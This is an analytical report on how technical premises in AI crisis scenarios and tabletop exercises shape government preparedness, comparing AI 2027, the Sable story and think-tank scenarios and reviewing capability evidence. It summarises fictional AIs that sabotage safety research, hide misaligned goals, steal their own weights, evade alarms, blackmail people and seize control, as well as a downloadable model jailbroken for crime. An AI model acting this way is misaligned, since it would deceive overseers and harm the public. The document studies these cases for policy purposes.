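# How technical assumptions in AI crisis scenarios shape policymakers' preparedness

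## What is an AI crisis scenario, and how can it affect what governments prepare for?

An AI crisis scenario is a description of possible future events in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes or worsens an emergency. Some writers publish these scenarios as stories. Governments, think tanks and AI companies also use them in tabletop exercises, where officials say what they would do. Typical plots include an untraceable cyberattack, a laboratory that may have lost control of its newest model, and a rival state that announces a breakthrough.

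Every scenario has technical premises, which are assumptions about what an AI system can do, how fast it can do it and what can stop it. A premise may be based on good evidence, it may be a guess, or it may be something the designer thinks is unlikely but wants to explore. Readers and players often cannot tell which. These premises affect real decisions, because governments draw on exercises when they choose preparedness measures, meaning the plans, legal powers, skills and equipment they put in place before an emergency.

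### Stories, forecasts, tabletops and wargames

Scenario fiction uses stories to help readers picture a possible future. The author does not have to think the events are likely, and nobody can fairly judge the story as right or wrong afterwards.

A forecasting scenario is also a narrative, but it includes dates and predictions that readers can later check. *AI 2027*, for example, has numerical forecasts in its notes. Readers can still find it hard to tell which details are forecasts and which are there to move the plot along.

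A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants play decision-makers facing a scenario. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) trains emergency planners in the technique. According to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, the scenario in the basic version stays the same while participants work through a list of problems. In more advanced versions, a facilitator gives them scripted messages that change the situation.

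Players have more power over events in a wargame because their choices change what happens next. They often play against an opponent who is trying to beat them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) includes players' influence on events in its definition of a wargame.

In a tabletop exercise, the designers write the technical assumptions into the script. In a wargame, the assumptions are also in the rules an umpire uses to decide, for example, whether cutting off a data centre stops an attack. The Ministry of Defence cautions that a game can teach false lessons if it overstates or understates the effect of some factor, and that umpires can become the dominant player. If a player orders a shutdown and is told it failed, that result reflects what the umpire or the designer of the rules believes about shutdowns.

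### Agents, escape and loss of control

Most scenarios that worry governments involve an AI agent, which is an AI model that uses software tools to take many steps towards a goal. An agent asked to fix a faulty program might read the code, change it, run a test, and try something else if the test fails, without a person approving each step.

Developers usually run untested agents inside a restricted computing environment. An agent escapes when it acts outside the environment its operators set up to contain it. An AI system self-replicates when it sets up working copies of itself on other computers without human help. This requires much more than escape, because the system must obtain the model's files, find computers powerful enough to run them and get the copy working. Neither event is by itself a loss of control. For example, an agent that uses an internet connection to tamper with an outside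 website has escaped, but the model still runs on its developer's computers and the developer can switch it off.

Loss of control means that people cannot direct, correct or shut down an AI system whose actions matter. Published definitions differ on how severe the situation must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a nearly identical definition, which covers both people passively handing over control and a system actively undermining the measures that keep it in check. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*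 (2026) describes a graded scheme that includes less severe cases. It runs from "deviation", through a "bounded" loss of control that does serious harm but that people can interrupt fairly easily, to a "strict" loss that is both serious and hard to interrupt.

How planners define loss of control affects what they prepare for. Emergency responders have the most to do when a loss of control is bounded. If planners reserve the term for cases with no clear way to regain control, they will tend to fund prevention and see almost no point in a response plan.

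Crisis scenarios are easier to judge with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about, including what the attacker needs. A scenario can jump from "the agent escaped" to "the agent was everywhere" without explaining where the copies ran, who paid for the computers, or why nobody noticed. A threat model has to include those details, so an engineer can check each step separately, which is very hard to do with a plot.

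### What a scenario is for

People use scenarios to explore the unknown, to rehearse a response and to persuade, and many exercises do some of each. But Francis McHugh, who wrote a wargaming manual for the US Naval War College in 1966, advised that designers should choose one main aim, either to give commanders practice in making decisions or to give them information to base decisions on. The Ministry of Defence repeats his advice.

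Exploration suits problems that nobody yet understands well. In *Infinite Potential*, an account of AI exercises at the US research organisation RAND, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that gaming can help when analysts do not know which factors matter or how they connect. A strange premise does no harm in this kind of work, and several contrasting premises are better than one. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) accordingly pick scenarios that differ from one another as much as possible, rather than the most likely ones. Exploration mostly produces questions. According to the Ministry of Defence, a wargame can show that something is plausible but not that it is probable, and a single run is a particularly weak basis for lessons.

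A scenario's premise can be less realistic when the scenario is used for rehearsal. Rich Girven, who describes the RAND programme as a way to rehearse crisis response, says explicitly that its goal is preparedness, not prediction. The scenario only has to produce the right kind of problem. If an exercise reveals that the interior ministry has no out-of-hours contact at the main water company, that is worth knowing whether or not an AI agent could really seize the pumps.

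Persuasion is the most demanding use of a scenario. It is also a recognised one, since FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the agency's standard guidance on exercises, includes "changes in perceptions" among the possible aims of a tabletop exercise. An official who has never thought about an AI emergency may need a vivid exercise to start, but often comes away believing the scenario's premise.

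A scenario may assume, for example, that nobody can shut the AI agent down. In a rehearsal, this assumption removes an easy solution and keeps the players working. In exploration, it is one of several settings, and the designers can compare it with a run in which shutdown works. Before a parliamentary committee, it is a claim about the real world, and the exercise provides no evidence for it. Problems usually start when one person writes a scenario for rehearsal and another cites it as a forecast.

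### From premise to policy

A scenario's premise can affect policy. It determines which choices the players have, and those choices shape what the players say they lack. The organisers then list these gaps in a report, and officials may fund the missing items or legislate for them.

The middle part of this path often follows a deliberate method. Smith and colleagues explain that at RAND, notetakers record the capabilities and plans that players ask for or that the discussion implies, and analysts present these as possible areas for investment. For ordinary emergencies, the last step also follows a set procedure. Organisations that follow FEMA guidance write an after-action report and an improvement plan, track each corrective action until it is complete, and use the results to set priorities for later years.

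An invented flood exercise shows what can go wrong even when everyone does their job properly. In the scenario, it is six in the morning, the dam above a town has failed, and the water will arrive in ninety minutes. The mayor, the fire chief and the hospital manager talk through their response and discover that the only road out runs along the river, that the hospital has no transport for patients who cannot walk, and that half the town would not hear the siren. The report on the exercise recommends buses, a second route and louder sirens. These recommendations are sensible, and the town will be safer if the council acts on them.

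The players had no decisions to make about the dam, so nobody noticed a lack of inspectors, and the report does not list them. The exercise tested the evacuation, so it does not show whether the dam is sound, how likely it is to fail, or whether spending the bus money on strengthening the dam would save more lives. A council that reads the report as a list of what flood safety requires will buy the buses and do nothing about the dam.

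If the story starts three days earlier, with a crack in the dam wall and heavy rain in the forecast, the players can call an engineer or lower the reservoir, and the report will probably recommend sensors and a bigger outlet valve. The recommendations change even though the town and the dam are the same. An AI exercise that opens after an agent has spread across the world will likewise produce different recommendations from one that opens with an odd entry in a laboratory's logs.

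The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a role-play that the US think tank ran in Washington in April 2025. Teams had to respond, under time pressure and with ambiguous intelligence, to a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. The hosts concluded that governments' existing ways of handling a crisis may fail when an AI threat moves fast and the facts are unclear. Huang's remark is about governments' actual plans, so anyone can check it by asking the agencies concerned. The hosts' conclusion depends on the scenario, because they wrote the speed and ambiguity into it.

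A scenario exercise can also fail to influence policy. Players may ask for something that another agency already has because nobody from that agency is taking part. The Ministry of Defence warns that a wargame is only as good as its participants. Analysts may overlook an important remark. A sponsor may shelve a result it dislikes, or the money may go towards a more recent event instead.

A more troubling problem arises when scenarios do shape preparations but rest on narrow assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues point to the United States, where officials derived a national list of target capabilities from 15 planning scenarios. Twelve of the 15 concerned terrorism, so the list leaned towards terrorism. They also cite the United Kingdom, where pandemic influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020. The government prepared for influenza and did not anticipate a disease like COVID-19,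 which people without symptoms could pass on.

Governments can get round the problem by looking for no-regret measures, which are worth having whichever premise turns out to be true. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a government can do much of its preparation without settling how likely a scenario is. Officials need only imagine that an unreleased model has copied itself to rented cloud computers today, then ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what legal powers that agency would need. This argument seems right for questions about responsibility, which cost little to answer. It is less convincing for expensive measures, such as duplicate communications networks, because governments with limited money need to consider how likely the scenario is before buying them.

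### Why designers speed things up

Crisis scenarios tend to compress events, either by presenting a long process as if it took hours or days or by leaving out steps it would need. Designers have legitimate reasons for doing this.

Senior officials have little time. The RAND sessions last two hours and require no preparation from players. Smith and colleagues chose this format so that they could repeat each exercise with many different groups, and Girven counts 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year. The Ministry of Defence also recommends that most wargames be cheap, frequent and small. But a two-hour session has room for perhaps two stages of a crisis, with a briefing before each, so a process that might take eighteen months has to be compressed into those stages.

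Players who have not prepared also need a world they recognise, so RAND's designers set their scenarios only 12 to 18 months ahead. They tell players to assume that politics and technology are much as they are today, apart from the changes in the script. The designers also chose the near date because AI was improving quickly and they wanted to see what a crisis might look like soon. A side effect is that any new AI ability the plot requires must arrive within those months.

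A crisis scenario also needs to force a decision. In a slow crisis, the reasonable course is often to wait, commission a study and meet again next month. Although waiting may be good government, it gives a notetaker little to record. A deadline reveals what the players lack by making them choose.

Compression can speed up the session or the events in the scenario. If a facilitator announces that a week has passed, only the session has sped up, and the players know it. If the script has an agent spread around the world within that week, the designer is making a technical assumption about the agent. This second kind of compression removes the time in which somebody might have noticed the agent and the steps at which somebody might have stopped it. For example, players cannot propose blocking the agent's payments for computers if the story begins after it has them.

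Exercise planners already have a place to record such choices. FEMA puts "assumptions and artificialities" on the agenda of the first planning meeting. The designers of an AI exercise could note there, for example, that they had the agent spread in a week to fit the session's two turns. They could also print the note in the final report, because readers might otherwise mistake the week for an estimate.

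## Which technical assumptions do AI crisis scenarios share?

Published scenarios are useful for studying compression and other technical assumptions because anyone can read the plot and see which steps it omits. Four works from 2025 and 2026 contain eight storylines that differ enough to be worth comparing.

Two of the scenarios are the alternative endings of *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. A third is the story of an AI called Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. SuperSummary's study guide to the book sets out the plot chapter by chapter. Two more are the endings of the "Plateau" scenario, in which AI progress slows during 2026. It is one of five scenarios, each with two endings, in *The future of AI*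 by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank.

*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) provides the last three scenarios. It followed a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held with Canada's Privy Council Office. The executive summary describes possible states of the world in 2030 but gives no chain of events, so some of the table cells for these scenarios are blank.

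The sample is hand-picked, so it cannot show what share of AI scenarios involve an escape or which plot is most common. It includes no films and omits well-known accounts of people gradually losing influence, such as Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. It can still refute a claim about all scenarios, since one prominent scenario without an escape shows that not every scenario needs one.

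| Storyline | From first warning to crisis | Must the AI escape? | Copies and coordination | Do defenders improve? | How people find out | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | About three months, September to December 2027 | No | 300,000 copies, later 400,000, working almost as one mind | Against spies, yes; the systems that monitor the AI fall behind | Company tests, then a leaked memo | A committee vote, or switching it off before 2028 |
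| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Same warning; the company shuts the AI down in time | No | Half a million copies, which contradict each other once they lose their shared memory | Yes, with outside experts and AI whose reasoning people can read | Tests, the leak, then contradictory answers | Cutting the shared memory, then shutdown |
| Sable, from SuperSummary | No warning that anyone recognises; about five months of hidden activity before a pandemic | Yes | One central copy directs the rest | Doctors do, but they rely on Sable | A disease that has already spread worldwide | Ending the race to build such an AI |
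| Centre for Future Generations, "A bright winter" | No crisis | No | Separate tools and assistants | Yes | A disappointing training run | Technical limits slow progress |
| Centre for Future Generations, "Decentralised mayhem" | A few months, from December 2027 | No, because people download the model | Many copies in the hands of different criminals | Yes, after heavy losses | The developer's warnings, then attacks | Better defences, though nobody can recall the model |
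| Cass-Beggs and da Mota, "Precarious Precipice" | – | No, because users mostly keep control | – | – | – | Coordinated regulation |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota, "Hyperpower" | – | No, because its owner controls it | A single superintelligence | – | – | International cooperation to make it serve everyone |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota, "Rogue ASI" | – | – | One or more superintelligences | – | – | International cooperation to prevent anyone building it |

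A superintelligence, or ASI, is an AI that far surpasses people at most or all mental tasks.

### Premises that recur

The scenarios with the worst endings depend on AI becoming far more capable within a few years, and in most of them this happens because AI does AI research. In *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-3 speeds up progress on training methods fourfold in March 2027. By September, its successor, Agent-4, has sped it up about fiftyfold, so that a week brings roughly a year's progress. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also suggest that automated AI research could drive the steeper of their possible paths. In "Decentralised mayhem", the jump in ability comes instead from a single training run with five times the computing power used for any earlier public model.

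*AI 2027* and the Sable story both assume that a huge number of copies of one AI can act together. *AI 2027* argues that these copies differ much less than the people in an organisation do, so they rarely form factions. In its slowdown ending, the company disrupts their coordination by locking their shared memory. Investigators then question isolated copies about their past research, and the copies tell contradictory lies. On this account, coordination depends partly on how engineers connect the copies, which defenders can change.

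In both works the AI also reasons in long strings of numbers instead of words, so its developers cannot read its plans. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a video version of the story in which Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies. The video's makers wanted Sable to be closer to today's language models. They say more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to create a dangerous situation.

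That may be right, but the change also gives defenders an opportunity they lack in the book. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the company builds a model, Safer-1, that has to reason in English. Safer-1 still has the wrong goals, but staff can see any serious plotting by reading its reasoning.

Competition usually rules out a pause in these scenarios. OpenBrain, the fictional American company in *AI 2027*, has a Chinese rival only two months behind, and its executives use this to argue against stopping. The Centre for Future Generations also expects commercial incentives and rivalry between states to encourage shortcuts on safety. This assumption is political, but it has the same effect on the plot as the technical assumption that people cannot switch the AI off, because the AI keeps running in both cases.

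### AI 2027: a fast crisis without an escape

*AI 2027* does raise the possibility of escape. In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that its current model, Agent-2, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection if it got out. *AI 2027* adds that the model's success over the following weeks would be "unknown and in doubt". A copy of Agent-2 leaves OpenBrain a month later, but only because Chinese spies steal it.

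AI research then speeds up through 2027, and *AI 2027* argues for this step in detail. It estimates how long human researchers would need to get from each level of ability to the next, then shortens the estimate to allow for help from AI. In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming everyone at everything in about a year, but the paper says this could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. A government could pass new laws and train new staff in five years, but in ten weeks it could use only what it already had.

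By September, Agent-4 has goals that differ from the ones OpenBrain tried to give it. AI 2027 attributes this to how the model is trained. Training mostly rewards success at hard tasks, and OpenBrain can check for honesty only in narrow areas, so the model learns to look honest elsewhere. AI 2027 calls its detailed account of these goals "best-guess speculation" and notes that researchers disagree about what goals such systems would have.

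In AI 2027, Agent-4 does not try to leave its data centre. As long as OpenBrain trusts it, it will get to design the next model, and it plans to make that model serve its own goals. AI 2027 considers escape possible but less likely, because somebody would eventually notice. It also gives arguments for escaping: Agent-4 might fail to control its successor, OpenBrain might respond weakly to an escape because it is in a race, and copies outside the company could act without waiting for approval.

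OpenBrain then catches Agent-4. Agent-3, the older model that OpenBrain uses to test Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at certain safety tasks, which suggests that the undisturbed copies were quietly sabotaging the work. Tools that examine Agent-4's internal activity also raise alarms. The discovery is a plot choice. AI 2027 calls it "very plausible" that nobody would have caught a real system doing the same, so the story is more favorable to the defenders here than it had to be.

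In *AI 2027*, someone leaks a memo of concerns by OpenBrain's human researchers to the *New York Times*, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide what to do. The committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and six to four to slow down in the slowdown ending, so two members' votes determine whether humanity survives. *AI 2027* describes the pressures on both sides but does not argue for either result.

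After the vote to continue, the plot relies more on assertion. OpenBrain applies some quick fixes, and "AI 2027" states only that they "didn't work". By November, Agent-4 has worked out how its own mind operates and used this knowledge to build Agent-5, which serves Agent-4. The story attributes the fast progress to 300,000 copies of Agent-4 working at sixty times human speed. But that much labour does not guarantee a scientific breakthrough by a particular month.

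Agent-5 makes itself useful to OpenBrain, then to ministers and generals. In December 2027 it could attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it keeps earning their trust. By mid-2028 it has almost complete control of OpenBrain's computers. It later makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 the AI they create together kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

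*AI 2027* compares predicting this part of its story to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player, and says it describes specific events because a vague claim that the AI finds a way to win would have taught readers less. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland says that he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, knowing that each added detail makes it less likely to come true.

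The AI in *AI 2027* therefore wins by being trusted, first inside its company and then in the government. A country that prepared for this scenario by learning to search for rogue copies on the internet would find none during the months that decide the outcome.

### Sable: an escape followed by years of waiting

Yudkowsky and Soares do include an escape, but their plot moves more slowly. They write in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* on the book's website that they wanted an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario". They think a real AI might become superintelligent almost at once, but that readers would have found this hard to believe.

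According to SuperSummary, the story begins when a company called Galvanic runs Sable overnight on 200,000 AI chips to solve mathematical problems. Within an hour, Sable's reasoning has changed so much that Galvanic's alarms no longer recognise thoughts about escaping. The story's explanation is that the alarms learned to spot danger in an older style of reasoning, but nothing in that explanation requires the change to happen so quickly.

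Sable has no internet connection, so it does not escape that night. But it knows that Galvanic will train it further on its answers, so while solving the problems it repeats certain thoughts to make the training strengthen them in every later copy. In a passage that AI in Context quotes, the book compares this to something Anthropic's model Claude tried in 2024, "but much more sophisticated". The general idea therefore has a precedent, but the book only asserts that a model could do it with much more sophistication.

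Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers a few days later, and copies on their networks begin to work together. Sable then steals its own weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, and gets 2,000 chips to run them on. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it might steal the weights by using corporate spies or hiding the file in ordinary data transfers, and might get the chips by paying with stolen cryptocurrency or blackmailing somebody into providing them.

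In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle on one route, because they believe that an AI with many options will find one that works. This is a serious argument, but engineers would struggle to test it because each route would meet different defences. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres, so stealing its ten-terabyte model the same way as before would take more than three months. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, is an eight-terabyte file, so a similar restriction at Galvanic might have given somebody time to notice the theft.

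Once free, Sable avoids training itself further because training could change its goals. This is one of the better-argued steps in the plot, and it explains the long wait that follows. Sable secretly replaces Galvanic's next public model with one of its own design. It then spends about five months earning and stealing money, befriending isolated people, gaining access to laboratories and sabotaging rival AI projects.

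The scenario gives little support for its next stage. Sable designs a virus that gives people cancer, and a distracted security monitor and other accidents allow it to spread from a San Francisco institute. Six months later, a tenth of the world's population is dead, and employers turn to machines that Sable runs. Three years after the night at Galvanic, Sable understands itself well enough to become a superintelligence.

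Agent-4 solves much the same problem in about two months. Both AIs need to build something more intelligent that keeps their goals, but their resources are very different. When Sable first escapes, it has only one per cent of the chips it used during its night at Galvanic, whereas Agent-4 stays put and can still use its company's data centres. Together, the two plots support the view in *AI 2027* that an AI could lose a lot by escaping.

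In *Why did you pick this setup?*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call the plot an illustration and say their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. They set the story close to the present partly because that made it easier to write. Their real prediction is the ending, which they believe almost every path would reach if the race to build such an AI continues.

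Finding a flaw in the virus plot therefore does not refute the book. But an official should not use the plot to choose between, say, better laboratory security and tighter control of AI chips, because the authors do not claim that events would follow it.

### When people do the spreading

"Decentralised mayhem", from the Centre for Future Generations, describes a global emergency in which no AI tries to escape human control. In 2027 a company called FrontierAI builds an agent that can work reliably for long periods. Rivals hire away its researchers and learn how to build one. Four months later another company, OmniAI, releases a comparable model that anyone can download, with safeguards meant to stop people retraining it for crime.

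A research group breaks the model's safeguards in December 2027 without making it less capable. The scenario assumes this step, and the rest of the plot depends on it. Criminals then use the model to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments. The individual attacks need not be clever, because they are numerous and small organisations have weak defences. In the first half of 2028, attackers take over thousands of American servers. The authorities contain the breach by shutting down the infected equipment, which costs billions of dollars.

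Nobody can withdraw the model once people have copied it, so there is no central system to switch off. But each attack runs on equipment that somebody can disconnect, and defences improve. By mid-2029 the world has settled into constant vigilance. The victims needed secure computers and a fast way to share warnings. A shutdown switch at OmniAI or a plan for negotiating with a rogue AI would have done little to help.

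### Are the escapes instant and the agents unstoppable?

The charge that AIs escape instantly does not fit these storylines. Only Sable clearly has to escape, and it first waits for Galvanic to retrain and release it. The closest thing to an instant step comes when Sable's reasoning changes within an hour, while it is still inside Galvanic's computers.

The charge that the agents are unstoppable is partly right, because Sable and Agent-5 both reach a point after which people have no realistic way to stop them. But *AI 2027* puts that point at about the end of 2027, roughly three months after OpenBrain first finds evidence against Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, the company gathers more evidence and successfully shuts Agent-4 down.

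In August 2027, officials in the story also agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres. It does not save them in the race ending, because Agent-5 keeps them from ever seeing evidence alarming enough to make them use it.

Some readers think the successful shutdown is the unrealistic part. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the race ending the only realistic path and says that the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". The dispute is about more than whether the shutdown works, because in the slowdown ending OpenBrain also has to find an honest replacement for Agent-4 within months, while its rival catches up.

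A better criticism of *AI 2027* and the Sable story is that their AIs make few serious mistakes after the decisive moment. Agent-4 gets caught once, and Agent-5 is more careful. Sable commits theft, fraud and sabotage for months without anyone tracing the crimes to it. Defenders of these scenarios would reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would avoid blunders. That may be true of a superintelligence, but Sable is not one until its third year, so its months of undetected crime need more support than that argument can provide.

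### Lists of assumptions, and what they leave out

The Centre for Future Generations gives each of its scenarios a section on its assumptions. The assumptions for "Plateau" include these four: extra computing power stops helping much once developers have used up the good data, AI agents struggle with tasks that have many steps, businesses adopt AI slowly, and investors lose interest. Readers can check each assumption against events without arguing about the story, and can drop the whole scenario if one turns out to be false.

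The assumptions listed at the start of a scenario may no longer hold once the story branches. "Decentralised mayhem" begins with an agent that handles long tasks reliably, which contradicts the second assumption on the baseline "Plateau" list. That list also omits an assumption the crisis depends on, that criminals can use a downloadable model at full strength. An official who checked only the list would miss this premise, which matters most for cyber defence.

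The think tank chose its scenarios by starting with 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and narrowing them to nine, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. Its staff treated each factor as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. They then removed combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policymakers, and grouped the rest.

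The Centre for Future Generations left out the combination of powerful downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy. That is a sensible way to choose scenarios for planning, but it means that the presence of misuse in every scenario with freely available powerful models is not evidence that misuse is likely.

The staff also removed combinations in which developers cannot reliably control an AI's goals but the AI is not good enough to speed up AI research that much, reasoning that such systems would be less capable and so less dangerous. Their method therefore largely excludes a moderately capable agent that disobeys its operators, does serious damage and gets shut down. *AI 2027* and the Sable story also omit that case, because their misaligned AIs are already superhuman or soon will be. Yet emergency responders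 would have the most to do in this bounded kind of loss of control.

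## Are AI abilities growing as fast as the scenarios assume?

The fastest crisis scenarios depend on AI taking over the work of improving AI. Researchers use their company's current model to write code and run experiments, so they finish the next model sooner. The next model is better at research, which shortens the wait for the one after it. If this loop is strong enough, abilities that would otherwise take many years arrive within months.

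Two obstacles slow the loop. Researchers have to test their ideas on expensive computer chips, and AI assistants do not add to the supply. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The premise therefore holds only if the assistants' help grows faster than these obstacles do.

*AI 2027* assumes that AI will speed up software research 1.9 times by the end of 2026, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), also by the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, Agent-3 speeds up this research fourfold in 2027, and Agent-4 speeds it up fiftyfold the same year. AI can do all of the company's coding by March 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year.

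### How the predictions have fared

The AI Futures Project grades its scenario by comparing the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. If the scenario had a measure rising by ten points over a period and it rose by five, the score is 50%. The group put overall progress in 2025 at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, so a step that takes a year in the scenario would take about eighteen months.

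Some AI abilities have grown more slowly than AI 2027 predicted. It expected models to solve 85% of SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software problems, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Its forecasters also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers. Other predictions were more accurate. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. As predicted, coding agents caught on with professionals, while agents for everyday errands struggled to find users.

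By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised the overall score to between 70% and 90%. It also recorded a clear miss. In the story, China merges its AI companies' work into a national project in mid-2026, but this had apparently not happened.

The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they average the grades. Counting every 2025 prediction equally gives 75% instead of 65%, because nearly half of them concerned computing power, which grew mostly as expected.

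Their forecast dates have changed more than these scores. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029, meaning he thought it equally likely to come before or after then. Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In April, Kokotajlo moved his to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The November revision was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a more advanced milestone would probably arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows the work. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds of the milestone arriving before 2029.

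### Did the authors oversell 2027?

The complaint that they did has some basis. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo predicted AI agents "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so", in an interview quoted in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). But Lifland later said on the AI Futures Project's blog that his own median for a superhuman coder had been 2030, whereas the scenario has one arriving in March 2027.

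A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been its authors' most likely single year and that their median estimates were somewhat later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), a longer reply prompted by news articles about their newer forecasts, followed in January. It traces their estimates over time and shows that they shifted gradually.

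The reply is statistically sound, because a forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still put most of the probability on later years. But a title with a year in it does not convey that, and the note came seven months after the story. An official who read the story as a schedule in 2025 would have thought the authors much surer of the date than they were. The authors' newest forecasts have moved back towards the year in the title, but they rest on evidence that nobody had in 2025.

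### Task time horizons

The best-known outside measure of how fast AI abilities are growing comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and defines each task's length as the average time taken by those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

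A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a person two hours. The horizon refers to the person's time, not to how long the model can work alone, and agents usually finish much faster than people. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day of anybody's job, because the people in METR's tests are like new hires who know nothing about the project, and real work is messier than the test tasks.

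In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. METR's Ajeya Cotra writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the record was about five hours in January 2026, when she guessed it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, she notes, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, although the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

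By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November it published results from a set with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that measurement is becoming more difficult. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the main results, which are that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

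The trend in AI time horizons is more trustworthy than any single estimate. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon tenfold from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than increasing it tenfold again to five hours.

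The pace in *AI 2027* would give models a horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, at a stricter standard of 80% success. Tripling a one-week horizon takes nearly six months at the current rate, so on this measure actual progress is probably at least half a year behind the scenario, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks. The "Plateau" scenario has been less accurate. It assumes that progress slows during 2026 and that agents struggle with tasks that have many steps, and neither is true of software.

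Both may still be partly true of work that is hard to check. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) gave six models some of the own tasks of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and none met the group's standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

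Training probably explains part of this gap. A developer can automatically reward a model for code that runs or a correct sum, but nobody can quickly score a choice of research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and adds that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

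The strongest evidence that the loop has started comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. It also reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

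Other reasonable analyses give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

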